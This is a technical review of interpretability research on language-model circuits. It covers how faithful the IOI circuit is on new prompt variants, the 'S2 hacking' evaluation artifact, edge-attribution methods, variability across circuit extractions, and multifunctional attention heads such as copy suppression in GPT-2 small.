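| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
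|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The full model still favours Mary over John on the new prompts, though less strongly. At the average logit difference, Mary is about eight times as probable as John on DoubleIO and three times as probable on TripleIO. The circuit's performance hardly drops. On TripleIO, it makes Mary about 24 times as probable as John, even though its description implies that it should fail on these prompts.

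### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits and named the effect *S2 hacking*, after the second occurrence of the subject (S2), which here is the second "John". It works as follows, with heads identified by layer and then number, both counted from 0:

1. On the original prompts, only John's name is repeated. The second "John" is therefore the only token whose connections to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads matter much, and the published circuit leaves out the corresponding connections from other tokens.
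2. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model registers that Mary's name is repeated as well. Duplicate Token head 3.0 responds about equally to the two repetitions.
3. To test the circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it with averages. This deletes the signal from the second "Mary", so head 3.0 now responds mostly to John's repetition.
4. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 inherit this imbalance. So does S-Inhibition head 8.6, which in the full model divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.
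5. The S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from John, and the Name Movers copy "Mary".

The ablation effectively turns a prompt with two repeated names back into one with a single repeated name, and that name is always the wrong answer. The circuit's success is therefore an artifact of the test, not evidence that the model solves DoubleIO this way. The effect can't appear on the original prompts because they contain no second repetition to delete.

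Not every head depends on it. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably helps explain why the model still usually prefers Mary.

The same thing could happen to other circuits, since patching can't detect connections carrying a property that never varies in the prompts. When someone tests the circuit on prompts where the property does vary, the ablation removes information that the full model uses. This can make the circuit look better or worse than the model, depending on whether that information was helping.

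A faithfulness score above 1 is thus a warning sign, although a researcher who only wants high task performance might welcome it. Mueller and colleagues separate high performance from matching the full model by using two measures, each computed over a range of circuit sizes. One rewards higher performance, while the other adds up the distance between faithfulness and 1, so it penalizes a score of 1.285 as much as one of 0.715. S2 hacking may not explain every high score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence, using zero ablation on a different kind of component.

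### New circuits with the same heads

Nainani and colleagues put connections back into the original circuit to find out how GPT-2 small solves the new prompts. Restoring connections from the second "Mary" to the three Duplicate Token heads and two Previous Token heads brought the circuit's behaviour closest to the model's on DoubleIO. Restoring connections from the first "Mary" made little difference. Nainani and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching and found no new Name Mover or S-Inhibition heads.

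The resulting DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits use the same 26 heads as the original circuit and keep all 110 of its connections. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 connections and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, so their overlaps with the original are 92% (110/120) and 85% (110/130).

The new circuits have a faithfulness of 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO, where the ideal score is 1. The TripleIO score is a clear improvement on the original circuit's 2.586. The gain on DoubleIO is small, because the original circuit was 0.285 above the ideal and the new one is 0.235 below it. Better evidence for the new DoubleIO circuit is that its added connections restore the competition between the two names seen in the full model's attention patterns.

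Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That seems fair for these two variants, but both stay close to the original templates. Wu and colleagues argue that different templates generally activate different circuits.

### Components, faithfulness and the algorithm

"The IOI circuit generalizes to DoubleIO" could be true or false depending on what "the IOI circuit" refers to:

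| Part of the claim | What happens on DoubleIO |
|---|---|
| List of components | The same 26 heads matter, with 10 more connections |
| Measured faithfulness | The original circuit scores 1.285 and overstates the preference for Mary |
| Algorithm in words | It throws out both names, but the model favours Mary |

The list of heads still holds under this change of prompt, but the faithfulness result and the algorithm don't. The measured faithfulness changes because the ablation deletes a signal that now matters. The algorithm fails, with or without ablation, because it doesn't specify what to do when both names are repeated.

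Evidence about one part of the claim therefore can't replace evidence about another. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defended their free mixing by pointing out that the algorithm doesn't mention objects, they were using the algorithm to decide where the circuit should be faithful. Their results show that the algorithm is a poor guide to this, because faithfulness depended heavily on the objects. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that certain components will stay in the circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. That would make the list of components more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that a description of what those components do is correct.

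A larger test suggests that circuits are often faithful on only a narrow range of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to IOI prompts or replacing the names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For GPT-2 small on IOI, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts in six of the seven pairs, and neither did in the seventh.

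Rai, Geva and Yao take the pairs that failed to transfer in both directions as their strongest evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different variants. The DoubleIO result calls for some caution, because the original circuit became unfaithful there even though the new circuit included all of its heads. A failure to transfer may mean that the model uses other heads, or only that the circuit lacks a few connections.

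The algorithm is the hardest part to repair. In all three types of prompt, the heads steer the model away from a repeated name, but this description doesn't predict which name the model will avoid when both are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found a partial answer in Previous Token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first in the prompt. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when Mary's name comes first. So the order of the names, which isn't part of the three published steps, seems to influence which name the model avoids.

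## When different inputs yield different circuits

If GPT-2 small handles the two name orders differently, as Nainani and colleagues' result on head 2.2 suggests, then circuits extracted separately for each order should differ. They do, but so do two circuits extracted from the same kind of prompt. A difference between circuits may mean that the model has two mechanisms, in which case a claim about the first circuit shouldn't extend to the second set of prompts. It may also mean that the extraction method is noisy, or that the model has several routes that do the same job and the method happened to keep a different one.

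Most comparisons count *edges*, the connections between two components. The *Jaccard index* is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150 = 0.33, so the index can look low even when half of each circuit is the same.

### How much circuits vary anyway

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation for EAP-IG, short for *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*. Patching every edge separately takes at least one run per edge, and a model can have tens of thousands of edges. EAP-IG estimates all their effects together:

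1. Run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, and record how much the value on each edge changes.
2. Move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. At each step, calculate how sensitive the performance measure $M$ is to the value on each edge.
3. Multiply the total change on the edge by the average sensitivity.
4. Average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

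For an edge that carries a single number $a_e$, the score on one prompt is

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{a_e^{K} - a_e^{0}}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}$$

where $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a_e^k$ is the edge's value on that input.

Méloux and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts in three ways and compared the resulting circuits. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

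| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample one dataset with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generate a new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Rewording the prompts changed the circuits no more than generating new prompts did, but the rows aren't quite comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. Resampling changed the circuits much more than new prompts did, which is odd because the two should add about the same amount of noise if the datasets are the same size.

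The circuits also depended on the method's settings. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the method produced circuits whose overlap with a typical one ranged from 0.086 to 1. Yet six of the seven had an error of 19% or 20%, so circuits with few edges in common can match the model about equally well.

Part of the noise comes from the formula itself. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the edge's value changed in only one of them. Wu and colleagues proposed a method called CEAP that weights each step by how much the value changed during it:

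$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\,\big(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\big)$$

Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays there, and the output's sensitivity to the edge is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. The edge has contributed 4 to the output. CEAP multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change in that step, which gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity, which gives 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Across four models and three tasks, circuits that CEAP extracted from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

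Even with a perfect formula, extracted circuits would vary somewhat because every sample of prompts is different. A difference between the circuits for two conditions is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between repeated extractions for one condition.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

EAP-IG normally averages over a dataset, which could hide differences between the circuits used for individual prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ACC++, a method that traces a circuit for each prompt by looking for what made each attention head attend where it did.

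How much a head attends from token $d$ to token $s$ depends on the score

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $\Omega$ is a matrix calculated from the head's weights. A standard factorization splits $\Omega$ into separate channels. Because each residual stream is a sum, ACC++ can work out how much each earlier component contributed through each channel. It removes the most important contributions one by one until the head no longer attends to $s$ above a threshold. The contributions it removed are the head's *signals*. ACC++ then does the same for the heads that sent them, and so on back through the model.

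This method takes a single run of the model and no corrupted prompts, so nobody has to choose a reference distribution. But removing a contribution means setting it to zero, which is itself a choice of baseline.

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings, each in both name orders, and grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. The result was different for each of three models:

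- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made little difference.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that mostly followed the wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, they showed some tendency to separate by name order, but several groups cut across both order and wording. Franco and colleagues suggest that this model is sensitive to finer details of the prompt.

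The groups were clearer when the comparison included channels as well as edges, and least clear when it included only components. A researcher who looked only at which heads took part could therefore miss much of the difference.

Head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, for example, takes part in GPT-2 small's circuits for both name orders but receives quite different signals in each. Franco and colleagues compared one representative prompt from each group. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", Kelly's name comes second. Four heads mark it with a signal that an AI model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". An S-Inhibition head writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to Kelly. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 can't use this signal to identify it and relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This fits Wang and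 colleagues' finding that the circuit depends more on a name's position than on the name itself.

The labels are suggestive at best, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had labels that passed a statistical test against random text. But Franco and colleagues measured the difference between head 9.9's inputs directly from the signals, so that result doesn't depend on the labels.

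The groups in Pythia-160M are less convincing evidence of separate mechanisms. Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". Most of the same heads carried matching signals in both. The main difference was that one head also acted on the second "to" in the commuting prompt, perhaps because the model has to tell the two uses of "to" apart. This difference in processing looks more like an extra step than a different way of finding the right name.

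Shared components with different signals also appeared across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order.

### Two groups of agreement templates

The sharpest split comes from subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Wu and colleagues used templates that range from a bare subject ("The book") to sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb ("The book next to the chairs"). They used CEAP to extract a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them.

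This is compatible with the overlap of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. They extracted one circuit from a whole dataset, which averages out differences between prompts, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, because a task can take countless forms and each might use its own circuit. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The model would then determine where a circuit claim applies, but a circuit could never fail within its task.

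They also tested whether *sparse* models, which are trained to have few nonzero weights, merge the circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may simply have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

All of this assumes that circuits with different edges are different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues report one case that tests this assumption more directly. They patched in a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt and found that it made the model favour singular verbs on another. If such reversals are common between the two groups, the boundary is real, but one case can't establish that.

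### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the assumption with a task that should need only one mechanism. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth word. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the model's training text, or from a control mixture of all four. The bands had matching word lengths, so they differed mainly in frequency.

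They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and each of five conditions, they extracted three circuits with ACDC, a method that tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. This gave 75 circuits.

At first the circuits seemed to specialize. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. Rare-word circuits were larger in four of the models. In the largest model, rare-word circuits got 92.1% of common-word prompts right, while common-word circuits got only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right.

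But the differences had much less effect on what the circuits did. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a *core* of edges found in all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, it rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by an average of 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which they call *transfer efficiency*, is 97%. It was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But the gains equal the full difference in accuracy between the core and the whole circuit, so the test seems to have used every edge outside the core.

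In the largest model, the core alone reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. The standard copying mechanism consists of heads that attend to the previous word and heads that copy what followed an earlier match. Both types were concentrated in the core.

Repeated extractions gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band, yet the three circuits performed almost identically on one another's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues call structural differences without matching functional differences *phantom specialization*. They think the model has redundant routes, and that small differences between prompts determine which route remains after pruning. Others have found several valid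 circuits in toy networks, and this result suggests that language models have them too.

They also patched the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and matching the bands made little difference. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap worked best late in the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could pass the test if both had computed the answer by then.

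The 71.7% figure is harder to reconcile with interchangeable circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges that common-word circuits use. When they repeated the core experiments on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Size is therefore a plausible explanation, but the circuits are interchangeable only on average across pairings.

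Such comparisons depend heavily on how the circuits are run. Many studies use *source-level* evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of the circuit's components, whereas *edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges. In the largest model, the core scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. A source-level test would make this very incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. It could also hide differences between two circuits that connect the same components in different ways.

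### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their method on small transformers that they trained to have two mechanisms. The first token of each prompt signaled whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. So before extracting any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

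| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, by word frequency (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Subject-verb agreement, by word frequency (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 98% |
| Copying or memorized table (small transformers) | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The method detected the two mechanisms. Circuits for one rule got 58% of the other rule's prompts right, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The overlap of 0.366 for word frequency is almost as high as the overlap between repeated extractions, though it looks low on its own.

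This was an easy case, though, because one rule used mainly attention and the other mainly MLP blocks. It doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts. The word-frequency tests could also miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own frequency band in all five models. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also removed most of the larger models' accuracy, which left little room for a difference to show.

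ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the circuits would transfer perfectly and the tests would not detect the difference. The tests also could not detect different signals passing along the same edge, which Franco and colleagues found at head 9.9.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept their arrangement fixed, whereas Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure. A model could easily use one mechanism for both rare and common words but two for different sentence structures. Still, the word-frequency result means that low overlap between circuits, or a neat grouping of circuits by template, isn't enough to show that the model uses two mechanisms.

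### Running each circuit on every condition

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing for a boundary by running each circuit on all the conditions. For two conditions, A and B, the procedure would be:

1. Extract at least three circuits for each condition, using the same method and threshold. They recommend five or more for models with at least a billion parameters.
2. Compare the overlap between A and B circuits with the overlap among repeated extractions from A alone and from B alone.
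3. Run every circuit on new prompts from both conditions, keeping only its selected edges.

Let $T_{ij}$ be the average accuracy of circuits from condition $i$ on prompts from condition $j$. A boundary between mechanisms predicts that

$$T_{AA} > T_{BA} \quad\text{and}\quad T_{BB} > T_{AB}$$

with both gaps larger than the variation between repeated extractions. Each inequality compares two circuits on the same prompts, because one condition may simply be harder than the other.

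Bayat Makou and colleagues compared Pythia-160M's circuits for copying prompts with and without ten extra words in the middle. The circuits had an overlap of 0.539.

| Circuit extracted from | Accuracy without extra words | Accuracy with extra words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without extra words | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with extra words | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The second circuit's drop from 92.4% to 88.9% is weak evidence of a failure to transfer, because the full model's accuracy also drops, from 98.7% to 88.4%, and the second circuit still does better than the first on the first circuit's own prompts. The first circuit is probably less complete. A difference in completeness may also explain many of the pairs of task variants in Rai, Geva and Yao's test where only one circuit worked on the other's prompts.

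If each circuit fails on the other's inputs, that is better evidence of a real boundary than a failure in only one direction. But each circuit might still lack only a few edges, as the IOI circuit did on DoubleIO prompts. If adding those edges fixes the failures, the model probably uses one mechanism with small variations.

Successful transfer can also mislead, as S2 hacking shows. A transfer test should therefore compare the circuit's outputs with the full model's outputs as well as with the right answers. Franco and colleagues' groups and Wu and colleagues' two sets of agreement templates would be good test cases for the full procedure, because both show clear structural differences and there is little evidence so far about transfer.

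### Circuit stability

Some of the apparent differences between circuits arise because an edge just above the threshold counts as part of the circuit and one just below it doesn't. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the threshold by giving every edge a number:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $L$ measures performance, $y$ is the right answer and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge $e$ ablated. Sun calls the full set of these numbers a *soft circuit*. To compare two kinds of prompt, one ranks the edges by importance for each and correlates the rankings. A model's *circuit stability* on a task is the average correlation between the rankings for its subtasks, with common subtasks given more weight. If the task can be divided in several ways, the stability is the lowest average.

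Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, using numbers of one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. With a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, such as problems where both numbers have the same length and problems where the first is longer. The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is only one, and most splits occur between 0.58 and 0.79.

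Performance differed between the families. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, and reversing the order sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model that applied one general method of addition should be equally accurate in either order.

Sun also tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" can't change its value, yet with them the model used measurably different circuits and its performance fell by 40%. When the expression also contains "and", high stability isn't necessarily desirable, because parentheses can change the value and a good model might well process the expression differently with and without them.

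Sun acknowledges that the measure doesn't detect when two different circuits carry out the same algorithm. Sun considers this a feature, because a model with duplicate mechanisms is less compact and may generalize less well. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know where an explanation stops applying, because interchangeable circuits, like those for rare and common words, could lower the score. The correlation also weights rank changes among unimportant edges as heavily as those among important ones, and Gemma-2 2B has more than 79,000 edges. The addition families are more persuasive than a low correlation alone, because the model's accuracy also differs between them.

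## What circuit components do outside the studied task

Comparisons between circuits start from a kind of prompt and look for the components the model uses to process it. The model runs the same attention heads and MLP blocks on every text, so these components also do something outside the task. A description based on one task leaves out this *off-task role*.

### A head that favours the wrong answer

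Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, also written L10H7, is one of two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, heads that lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They found that its main role there is *copy suppression*, which has three steps:

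1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

The IOI behaviour is a special case of this. The Name Movers copy "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. This does harm because "Mary" is the right answer, though not enough to change the model's answer. The same operation helps in the proverb, where copying is wrong. The harm on IOI prompts is not unusual, because although head 10.7 reduces the model's average *loss* (the prediction error that training minimizes), it makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves.

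McDougall and colleagues also sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from the context, and the head attended to that word and suppressed it. This is weaker evidence about what the head does on the other 95% of tokens, where its effects are smaller.

Suppression helps on IOI if it acts on the repeated name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a negative head in GPT-2 medium that attends to the second mention of that name, suppresses it, and contributes more to the right answer than any other head. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes heads that suppress the repeated name in three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. It is therefore hard to infer from the label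 "negative" whether a head helps, even on the same task.

### Checking the description against the weights

An attention head's weights are the same on every input, so McDougall and colleagues could test much of their description of the head without choosing prompts. One part of the weights determines where the head attends, and another determines what it outputs.

One test of the head's output was to calculate its effect on the logits if it attended only to a given token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. On real text, the same was true in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". The 84.70% figure weights every token equally, although these words are far more common in text than most of the tokens that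 pass the test.

McDougall and colleagues tested the head's attention by giving it an input representing a confident prediction of one token and calculating how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the head attended most to that same token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so a head that just attended to copies of the current word might also pass. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the current word in place of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

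Both tests use idealized inputs, but the real residual stream also contains a lot of other information. On tokens where the head matters most, McDougall and colleagues took the input it received from the words it attended to and replaced it with the idealized version. The head's attention to those words had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. So the weights show the head's general tendency but don't fully determine its behavior in a given sentence.

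### What "76.9% explained" means

McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head is attending to. Their measure is

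$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{keep}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{remove}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}_{\text{keep}}$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal output when only the head's copy suppression is kept, and $\bar{D}_{\text{remove}}$ is the average when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced with its mean. For example, if $\bar{D}_{\text{remove}}$ were 0.100 and $\bar{D}_{\text{keep}}$ were 0.0231, the result would be 76.9%, which is the value reported in the paper.

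The 76.9% figure compares two averages, so tokens where the head has a large effect count for more, and the figure isn't the share of the time that the head performs copy suppression. The description also works better on those tokens, explaining 88.1% of the effect in the top 1%.

The share of head 10.7's effect that copy suppression explains also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss can't cancel out. A head that does something else would also score above zero. McDougall and colleagues found that the restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 scored highest.

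Most importantly, the test takes the head's actual attention as given and only filters it. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier word. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after they included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head suppresses copying or by how much.

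The wider description still helps explain why the preference for Mary barely fell when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers. Without those heads, nothing copies "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. The Backup heads instead compensate by attending more to "Mary" and copying it.

### Heads with several jobs

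Head 10.7 has one main role that looks different on different tasks. Other heads seem to have roles with little in common, and researchers call such heads *polysemantic*.

A clear example comes from *successor heads*, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters by using the weights to check whether a head favours the next item in a sequence over the sequence's other items. They then ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text to see where its strongest successor head, head 12.0, reduced the loss.

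Only 38.2% of the reduction came from predicting the next item in a sequence. About a third came from copying earlier words, predicting a later item that wasn't the next one, and completing acronyms, such as helping to predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four behaviours. The test that identified the head couldn't have found the acronym completion, because it only compared items within a sequence.

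Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small to estimate how many do more than one task. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few *features* at a time, many of which respond to a recognizable pattern. For each head, they examined the ten features it contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

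Kissane and colleagues checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8… Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss for both tasks.

This confirms that one head has two functions, but the 90% estimate depends on human judgment about which features are related. Kissane and colleagues note that they may have missed a common pattern in some heads. Someone could miss copy suppression, for example, because suppressing "Adobe" and suppressing "Beijing" look unrelated until one notices that the model was about to copy each word.

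Elhelo and Geva (2024) give a much lower estimate in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They used the weights to test heads for 20 relations, such as country to capital or word to first letter, and grouped the relations into four categories. Among the heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one category. The method probably misses many functions, because it can only find those that link one token to another and were listed in advance. Still, every head they checked from earlier circuit studies had additional functions.

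*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that each head performs more functions in larger models. Elhelo and Geva's results suggest the opposite trend, at least for the relations they tested. But Llama-3.1 8B also scored 11%, so the design of the Llama models may explain part of the difference.

Even on a single task, a head's role can depend on what the other heads are doing. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fitted a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on) for every head in four Llama models to maximize performance on a task. The fitting was done both with a slight pressure to keep heads on and with a slight pressure to turn them off. A head that stays on despite the pressure to turn it off counts as helping with the task. On grammar tasks, 68% to 73% of heads helped in at least one of ten runs, but no more than 1.5% helped in all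 ten. Results on mathematics tasks were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads helping in every run.

Nam and colleagues conclude that many different sets of heads are each sufficient for a task, and that a head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. This doesn't necessarily mean that a head's role is unstable in normal use, when every head is fully active.

### Components that several tasks share

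If heads have general roles, we might learn something about one task from the circuit for another. Merullo and colleagues tested this by comparing IOI with the Colored Objects task. Each prompt in that task gives an example question with its answer, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the GPT-2 medium circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects, and finds that 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%, are the same. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and Mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the step between, where inhibition heads (Wang and colleagues' S-Inhibition heads) steer the Mover heads away from the wrong name in IOI, while other heads direct them towards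 the right colour in Colored Objects.

On the Colored Objects task, the model always chooses one of the three colours but gets only 49.6% right. Its inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

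This intervention is good evidence about the mechanism, though it isn't a practical way to improve the model because it requires knowing the wrong answers in advance. The inhibition heads influence the mover heads in the same way on a quite different kind of prompt, so this part of the IOI circuit holds well beyond the original templates. "Indirect object identification" is therefore too narrow a name for what these heads do. Merullo and colleagues see them as part of a more general mechanism for choosing between alternatives in a text.

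### Consistency and specificity

Overlap between two tasks' circuits is less informative if the circuits for any two tasks would overlap as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard versions of a school science test.

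They measured two properties. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts recur across examples of one task, and *specific* if it matters more to that task than other tasks' circuits do. They worked in four steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, select the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores.
2. Define the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the examples.
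3. Measure consistency as *reuse*, the average share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit.
4. Set each task's circuit to zero in turn, and measure how much accuracy falls on every task.

If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit, the *specificity gap* for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 59.3 points on average. The gap is 0.7 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the others.

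Li and Subramani did this for whole components and again for individual MLP neurons. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate a part's importance in different ways.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse within a task | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
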